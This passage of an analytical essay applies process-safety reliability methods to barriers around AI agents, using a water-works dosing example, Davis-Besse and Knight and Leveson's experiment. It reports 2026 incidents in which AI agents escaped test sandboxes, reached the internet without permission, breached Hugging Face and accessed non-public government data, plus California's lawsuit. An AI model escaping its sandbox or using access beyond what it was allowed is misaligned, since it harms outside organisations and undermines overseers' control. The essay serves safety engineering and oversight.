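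Some operators also grade the condition of their safety systems from A (best) to F (unacceptable). The Norwegian regulator collects test and failure counts for equipment such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, and publishes the results every year. A company can therefore see whether its valves fail more often than the industry average.

For the interlock at the water works, such a record might read:

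```
barrier          interlock at the dosing controller
requirement      dose never above 3.0 mg/L, at any flow
last test        2 September, passed as found
not covered      flow meter with real water
impairment       standby pump not yet included in the limit
compensation     standby pump locked off
agent's work     may continue while the lock is in place
owner            control engineer
next test        2 December
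```

The line on impairments is useful because a barrier is often weakened but not completely broken. People who were not there when a colleague found a weakness can also learn about it from this line.

A shared record might have changed what happened at OpenAI. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how much the agents' messages mattered. If the team had marked the package server as impaired in it in May, everyone who planned a test behind that server would have seen the entry. The record would also have needed to list the work that had to stop, because the responders on 27 June knew about the board and the test still continued.

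### How long the failures of 2026 lasted

The dates of Anthropic's tests and the attack on Hugging Face come from the companies' own reports. Two other cases rest on weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cites a legal complaint alleging that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August. In the other case, the model that escaped from OpenAI's training sandbox on 20 September was reportedly out for about two and a half hours.

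| Case | Barrier that failed | Failure began | Time before anyone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Network isolation of the test machines | By April | At least 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
| OpenAI's package server | Limits on internet access through the server | 26 May | Very little | An OpenAI team, but the server stayed in use until 5 July |
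| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The same limits, after repairs | 8 July | Up to 8 days | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach on 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July |
| Australian government websites | Controls on non-public data | June | Reportedly until August | OpenAI or an outside party |
| OpenAI's training sandbox | Network limits of the sandbox | 20 September | Reportedly about 2.5 hours | OpenAI |

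The affected organisations were not a dependable source of warnings. Two of the three in Anthropic's cases had not detected anything when the company contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its report on 30 July. PyPI, the public registry where programmers share Python software, automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after a Claude model published it, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

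Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found all three cases by the next day. The evidence was already in its records, some of it months old, but the company did not look for it until it had a reason to. A weekly search of those records for outside connections would probably have found the first case in April.

OpenAI's delays had more to do with its response. The company knew of the unauthorised internet access at about the time it began, but did not take the server offline for 40 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and reports that OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Recording only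 the time to detection would miss most of this delay, so organisations should also record how long staff take to understand an alert and to stop the activity.

The times in the table get shorter towards September, which is encouraging but weak evidence of a trend, because there are only five cases from two companies and the failures differ. The table also leaves out any failures nobody has noticed yet, which would have the longest times.

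### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about it. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and had ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.

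According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. The attorney general's announcement, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". This is a stronger claim than the complaint's, because an agent can escape its operators' control without attacking anybody. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count and not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details, so outsiders can't tell which barriers failed in most of these cases or for how long.

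The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on who discovered the Hugging Face attack. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, its staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and told it on 20 July that the activity was probably related to the breach. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier, so in both versions OpenAI learned of the attack after Hugging Face did.

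The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from those practices. It also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

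### What the companies changed

After the attack, OpenAI decided to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. Staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also plans regular automated security tests and a central process for handling incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as promising "more isolated" test environments and significantly more spending so that it can intervene sooner. In October, OpenAI also cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training.

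Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It then said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also began talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

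These measures match the faults the companies found, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. OpenAI's sandbox failed again on 20 September, less than a month after the company published its plan, although staff apparently noticed within hours. The disclosure about disabled monitoring followed in early October. More encouragingly, OpenAI's agents found no easy and undetected way out of the strengthened environment, but the company ran that test on its own system.

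Both companies also argue that the safeguards on their public models would have caught or blocked the behaviour in these incidents. They had switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. The claim is plausible, but the test environments still need barriers that work when those safeguards are off.

Seeded tests would provide better evidence. A small team would open forbidden connections from inside a sandbox at random times, without warning the monitoring staff, and record whether the staff noticed each one and how long they took to close it. If the staff caught all 300 connections in such a test, the rule of three would put the miss rate for connections of that kind below 1%, with 95% confidence. An agent that chose its own route might still evade detection more often. The companies could publish these results without revealing how their barriers work.

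Whether an alert within 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly harm can occur. An agent can delete a database or empty an account in far less time. At the water works, if the control server's rate limit still worked, the dose could rise by no more than 0.05 mg/L in half an hour, and the duty operator could reverse the increase before it harmed anyone.

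## How far a single barrier can be relied on

If the dosing interlock passes its proof test on 2 September and fails the next day, it protects nobody until the next test on 2 December, and staff at the works don't know it has failed. The danger depends on how often the interlock fails and how often it is needed in the meantime, both of which engineers can roughly estimate.

### The chance that a barrier is down

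The usual measure of a barrier's reliability is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive this probability by assuming that the barrier fails at a constant rate *r* and that failures stay hidden until the next test. They also assume that tests take place at a regular interval *T*, find every fault and lead to immediate repair.

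At time *t* after a test, the chance that the barrier has failed is 1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. This is zero just after the test and rises until the next one. A demand can come at any moment, so the measure is the average over the interval:

(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) d*t* = 1 − (1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>)/(*rT*)

When *rT* is small, the result is close to *rT*/2, which is the failure rate multiplied by half the interval, the average time a hidden failure lasts. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) also gives this formula.

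Suppose a barrier fails once in five years on average, so that *r* is 0.2 a year:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the barrier is down | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| One year | 9% | 18% |
| Five years | 37% | 63% |

After five years without a test, the barrier has more likely failed than not.

The rate is invented, but it is not far from what the process industry assumes. Under the international standard for safety systems in that industry, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), a plant may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Real rates also vary between sites. According to the 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. The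 0.8% for monthly tests could therefore be anything from 0.3% to 2.5%.

Tests that miss some faults change the result much more. If a test covers a share *c* of the faults, and only a complete overhaul at interval *L* finds the rest, the average is roughly:

*c* × *rT*/2 + (1 − *c*) × *rL*/2

With an overhaul every five years, the exact averages are:

| Faults that the test covers | Monthly tests | Yearly tests |
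|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 95% | 3% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 16% |

A monthly test that misses one fault in five leaves the barrier down about as often as a perfect yearly test would.

The Norwegian guideline also handles imperfect tests by adding a fixed probability that a barrier fails in a real emergency even though it has just passed its test. This suits faults present since installation, such as an interlock programmed with the wrong limit. Running the same type of test more often never reduces this probability.

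### Daily attempts

Probability of failure on demand was designed for barriers needed less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. An agent may attempt a forbidden action much more often, because it misreads a task or keeps reading the same planted instruction. The relevant probability is then that the agent attempts the action after the barrier fails but before a test finds the fault.

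Suppose the agent makes *d* attempts a year at random times. If the barrier fails with time *u* left until the next test, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 1 − *e*<sup>−*du*</sup>. The failure is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so the average over all failures is:

1 − (1 − *e*<sup>−*dT*</sup>)/(*dT*)

The earlier formula, with attempts in place of failures, gives the chance that an agent gets through a failed barrier before a test finds the failure. If the agent makes one attempt a day on average, that chance is 97% with monthly tests, 37% with daily tests and 2% with hourly tests.

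The 0.8% for monthly tests is misleading on its own. With 365 attempts a year, it gives an average of three successful attempts a year, but they come in bunches, with about 15 after an average failure. If the first wrong dose does the harm, the works should count the bunches instead of the successful attempts. A bunch occurs about every five years, almost as often as the barrier fails, so the monthly test shortens each bunch but prevents hardly any of them.

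For this reason, HSE and the Norwegian guideline measure a barrier by its dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more than once a year. The choice of measure can greatly affect how a barrier rates on the international standard's four integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most reliable. A barrier with a 0.8% chance of failure on demand falls within level 2, but the same barrier has 0.000023 dangerous failures per hour, more than twice the highest rate that level 1 allows.

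Hourly tests would reduce the bunches to about one every 240 years, but only if the agent stops as soon as a test fails. If the test sends an alarm and staff take eight hours to stop the agent, it gets through the barrier in 30% of failures instead of 2%. The runtime should therefore stop the agent automatically when a test fails.

Keeping a plant running while its safety devices are repaired can reduce safety more than hidden faults in those devices do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate this for a pair of devices that each fail about once in 114 years, with yearly tests and repairs that take a month. Hidden faults leave the pair down 0.0026% of the time. Repairs add nothing to this if the plant stops for them, but if staff take both devices out of service for every repair and keep the plant running, the repairs add 0.15%, nearly 60 times as much as the hidden faults.

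HSE's rule of thumb for systems with rare demands is to test a barrier about ten times as often as it fails or is needed, whichever is more frequent. A barrier that fails every five years and faces one attempt a year would need a test every five weeks. With daily attempts, it would need a test every 2.4 hours, and in about 5% of failures the agent would get through before a test found the fault. A script can easily test a control server that often, but testing a dosing pump's interlock means diverting the pump to a tank, which nobody can do ten times a day. The interlock therefore has to be placed where the agent's attempts seldom reach it.

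### Adding another barrier

Suppose the works adds a second barrier with the same failure rate, and either barrier alone can stop the agent. Engineers test both on the same day each month. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both are down, averaged over the interval between tests, is the mean of (*rt*)², which is (*rT*)²/3, or 0.009%. This is about 90 times lower than the chance that a single barrier is down.

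Squaring the 0.8% would give 0.007%, which is slightly too low because the barriers are tested at the same time and each is most likely to be down just before the test. For three barriers tested simultaneously, the Norwegian guideline doubles the product of their individual probabilities of being down.

The larger error is to assume independence at all. A common-cause failure is one event or fault that disables several barriers together. At the works, a power cut could disable both the firewall and the control server, or an engineer could load the wrong settings into both. Engineers usually write *β* for the share of a barrier's failures that also disable the other one. The chance that both are down is then approximately:

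(*rT*)²/3 + *β* × *rT*/2

With *β* at 10%, this comes to 0.09%, ten times the figure for independent barriers. Shared failures account for nine-tenths of it, so reducing the faults specific to each barrier would help very little. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar result for a set of three sensors of which two must work. With 10% of failures shared, the shared failures account for about 87% of the total.

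*β* is hard to measure. The Norwegian guideline describes the checklists for estimating it as based mainly on engineering judgement, because there is little data to calibrate them. It also warns that multiplying the figures for several protection systems is rarely justified, because the systems tend to share test days, locations and power supplies.

Staggering the tests adds almost no expense. If the works tests one barrier on the first of the month and the other on the fifteenth, the independent part falls from 0.009% to 0.006%. The 61508 Association recommends checking the other barrier too whenever a test finds a fault. If the works does both, it would find shared failures after a quarter of a month on average instead of half, and the total would fall from 0.09% to about 0.05%.

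A second barrier helps much less if nobody tests it. If one barrier is tested monthly and the other goes five years without a test, both are down at once 0.3% of the time, which is less than three times better than the tested barrier alone.

For an agent that makes one attempt a day, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Average time between failures that let the agent through |
|---|---|
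| One barrier, monthly tests | 5 years |
| One barrier, hourly tests that find 80% of faults | 23 years |
| Two barriers, monthly tests, a tenth of failures shared | 46 years |
| One barrier, hourly tests that find every fault | 240 years |
| Two barriers, monthly tests, no shared failures | 320 years |

One barrier with excellent tests can therefore be safer than two barriers with ordinary tests. But an hourly test that finds every fault is about as hard to achieve as two barriers that have no faults in common.

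### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Programmers once hoped to get independent failures by writing the same program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions from one specification, and a voter compares the results and selects the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely be wrong on the same input.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared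 the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

All 27 programs were right on more than 99% of the inputs, 23 were right on more than 99.9%, and six never failed. Some of the million inputs made eight programs fail, although the chance of even one such input would have been below one in a billion if programs with these failure rates had failed independently.

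Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage Ganssle quotes on his blog for engineers. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

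The experiment shows that having different people write the programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. It covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so it cannot give a value of *β* for other software. Extra versions can still be useful, because a vote can correct mistakes that only one program makes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

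The old objection to N-version programming was its cost, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with it again. The works could have a model write three permission checkers in an afternoon and use the majority result. But all three could contain the same error if the specification has an ambiguous sentence, and versions from one model may well have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

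Barriers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A permission checker and a relay that limits a chlorine pump's speed share no code and can fail for different reasons. But if the same engineer designed both and misunderstood how much chlorine is safe, both could allow an unsafe dose.

### Faults that an agent looks for

The formulas describe failures from wear, such as a relay corroding or a meter drifting, which happen at random times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the benefits of duplicating hardware against wear do not carry over directly to software. Copies of a faulty program all contain the same fault from the start, whereas relays wear out at different times.

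Most of the 2026 failures were of this other type, like the misunderstanding that left some of Anthropic's test machines online. With a fault like this, the barrier is either working or down, so an average over time describes neither state. The international standard states that many such causes can currently be assessed only qualitatively.

Wrong settings also tend to appear during changes such as updates and repairs, so testing right after each change is more useful than running the same test on a fixed day each month.

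The model fails more seriously when an agent searches for a way through the barrier, because the agent's attempts are not random. It can also cause faults that would not otherwise have occurred, for instance by overloading a proxy until it fails. A failure rate *r* cannot describe an old flaw that becomes dangerous only when an agent finds it.

The same skill can defeat several barriers, which makes them dependent even if they have no parts in common. Suppose the works installs a new model. There is a 10% chance that the model is skilled enough to get past nine software barriers in ten, and a 90% chance that it would get past only one in a hundred. Its overall chance against one barrier is:

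0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9%

Multiplying this by itself suggests a 1% chance against two barriers. The correct figure is:

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 8.1%

The second software barrier hardly helps, because a model that defeats one will probably defeat the other. If the second barrier is instead an interlock that is down 1% of the time, regardless of who sends the command, the chance of getting past both falls to 0.1%. These numbers are also invented, but the same effect appears whenever people are unsure how capable an agent is. Against an agent that searches for ways through, the best addition to a software barrier is a barrier that the agent's skill cannot affect.

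### When a barrier counts

The process industry has a method for deciding which safeguards to include in such a calculation. Layers of protection analysis starts from an event that could cause harm, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that by the failure probability of each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives three minimum conditions:

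- The safeguard is effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other safeguard in the calculation.
- It is auditable, so people can regularly confirm that it still works.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, has a longer list of conditions that includes management of change and access security, meaning controls against unauthorised or accidental alterations. A barrier whose settings the agent can edit would fail the access security condition.

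Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If an operator's mistake starts the accident, a safeguard that relies on the same operator to correct it does not count. When one cause can disable two safeguards, the analyst counts only one of them. Primatech suggests counting the less reliable one to be cautious.

At the water works, the accident starts when the agent tries to change the dose. The barriers then qualify as follows:

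| Barrier | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's prompt | No, because it depends on the model that is making the mistake |
| Permission checker in the runtime | Only if the agent's code cannot alter the runtime or bypass it |
| Duty operator's approval | Only for requests that reach her, and HSE would typically assume that she fails one time in ten |
| Control server's credential check | Yes, but for less than a tenfold reduction in risk unless its makers followed the safety standard |
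| Interlock with its own flow meter | Yes, if the tests include the meter |

The limit on the control server is the most credit that the international standard allows an ordinary control system. Even with a year of perfect hourly tests, the works could not claim the 240 years in the earlier table.

A safeguard can protect against one accident and not another. If an attacker takes over the control server and sends a command for the wrong dose, the server's credential check can't be relied on, because it is compromised too. The agent's sandbox and the operator's approval don't help either, because the command never passes through them. Only the interlock and the pump's size then protect the town. Listing six barriers in front of the dosing controller can hide the fact that, for some accidents, only one of them applies.

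If the server and the interlock both count as barriers and share no failures, the dose would exceed the limit about once in 210 years. The server, tested monthly, fails and lets the agent through about once in five years, so the interlock faces a new series of attempts only that often. The interlock, tested every 13 weeks and with the same failure rate, is down 2.5% of the time.

This works only if somebody notices when the interlock acts. HSE wants protective systems to indicate when they have been triggered. If nobody noticed, the agent would keep sending forbidden doses every day, and one would get through the first time the interlock failed.

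### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Engineers had good reasons to trust the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It was a solid object with no software or settings, and *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the thickness of its carbon steel as 6.63 inches (17 cm).

In March 2002, a nozzle that passed through a reactor's lid tipped over while workers were repairing it and came to rest against the next nozzle. Sound steel would have held it upright, but water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and dissolved the steel beside it, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 cm²). There, only the lid's stainless-steel lining, about 9.5 mm thick, still held back the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, and it was not designed to carry that load.

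The damage had developed over several years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists signs that plant staff missed. Boric acid had clogged filters, collected on the fins of air coolers and left large deposits on the lid. Staff had seen acid on the lid in April 2000. The plant had often postponed the inspections and maintenance that could have revealed the damage.

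The industry had considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that severe corrosion was unlikely because somebody would detect a leak first. The regulator agreed, but the argument relied on a check that nobody carried out properly. In 2001, the regulator asked plants to inspect their nozzles, and Davis-Besse got permission to wait until a shutdown early the next year. The operating company later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the regulator to keep the plant running. It paid $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects.

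The lid was the only thing keeping the cooling water in. A rupture would have released the water and started the plant's emergency systems, so the plant had other protection against a disaster. Although the lid was a simple barrier with a large safety margin, it became dangerous once people stopped looking at it closely.

The NRC later ordered susceptible plants to examine the lid's surface for leaks and acid, and to use methods that find cracks before they leak. In 2010, one of these required inspections again found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse. The NRC said the cracking could have led to a similar situation without the inspection.

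The steel also thinned over years, during which an inspection could have revealed the damage. Most software barriers fail without warning. For example, one wrong entry in a firewall rule can open it completely while everything else looks normal. However, software is much easier to test, and the works can run tests in an hour when a nuclear plant would have to shut down for comparable ones.

### When one barrier may be enough

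Industry still relies on single pressure vessels after Davis-Besse, because a second vessel around each one would often be impractical. Engineers know how steel weakens, build in a safety margin and inspect the vessel on a schedule. People could rely on a single access barrier in a similar way if they understood how it fails and kept checking it.

Physical disconnection is the best candidate for a barrier that can be relied on alone. If the dosing controller has no network connection and staff set the dose at a panel beside the pump, the agent has no connection to search for flaws, and a more capable model gains no advantage. Somebody could still connect a laptop or fit a modem for remote maintenance, but an engineer can check for that by walking along the cables, which is easier than proving that a firewall has no flaws. Disconnection also protects only against direct commands, so the agent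 could still send a misleading note to a fitter.

A verified layer, such as the agent framework that Moon and Varshney verified, is different because a correct proof stays valid over time, and the agent cannot find an exception to it by trying harder. The works would still have to keep testing that no route bypasses the layer.

Adding barriers may also weaken protection. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, has argued that extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure, because one of them may be the thief, the others may assume that a colleague will act, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can also make machines less reliable overall, because it adds components that can fail.

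Adding a second barrier can make the works less safe if the extra confidence leads to less frequent testing. Suppose the works has one barrier, tested monthly, that is down 0.8% of the time. It then adds a second and switches to testing both yearly. By the formulas, the chance that both are down is 1.2% if they fail independently, and 1.9% if they share a tenth of their failures.

Each new barrier will also sometimes refuse legitimate work. An interlock that wrongly stops the chlorine leaves people with untreated water, and staff who have to restart the pump every week will look for a way to switch the interlock off. A new proxy or gateway is also one more program an agent might take over.

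These objections are strongest against barriers that resemble existing ones. A third permission checker, for example, adds complexity and shares most of the weaknesses of the first two. The objections are much weaker against an independent interlock. The makers of the Therac-25 removed interlocks of this kind, and patients died from software errors that the interlocks could have stopped.

The international standard's highest integrity level is for a function that fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Under the standard, plants should avoid relying on a single function at this level where reasonably practicable, because that performance is hard to reach and to maintain for the life of the plant. If an analysis calls for this level, the standard recommends making the process itself safer or adding other layers of protection. A plant that still relies on one such function needs either an explicit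 demonstration through analysis and testing, or extensive experience with the components and enough failure data.

Whether one barrier is enough depends on the harm the agent could do. One barrier with a yearly test is enough if the worst the agent can do is spoil a draft report that staff can restore, or if it only reads ordinary sensor data. One barrier might also be acceptable for actions that cost money but injure nobody, provided a script tests the barrier more often than the agent attempts those actions and a failed test stops the agent.

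A wrong chlorine dose can injure a whole town, so the works should not depend on the control server alone, however good its test results are. The interlock is worth its cost because it operates differently and has its own meter. A smaller dosing pump might be better still. If it could deliver no more than 3 litres an hour at night, when the flow is lowest, the dose could not exceed the safe limit even if every other barrier failed. The works would then need a larger pump for the day and a reliable, tested way to disconnect it every evening.
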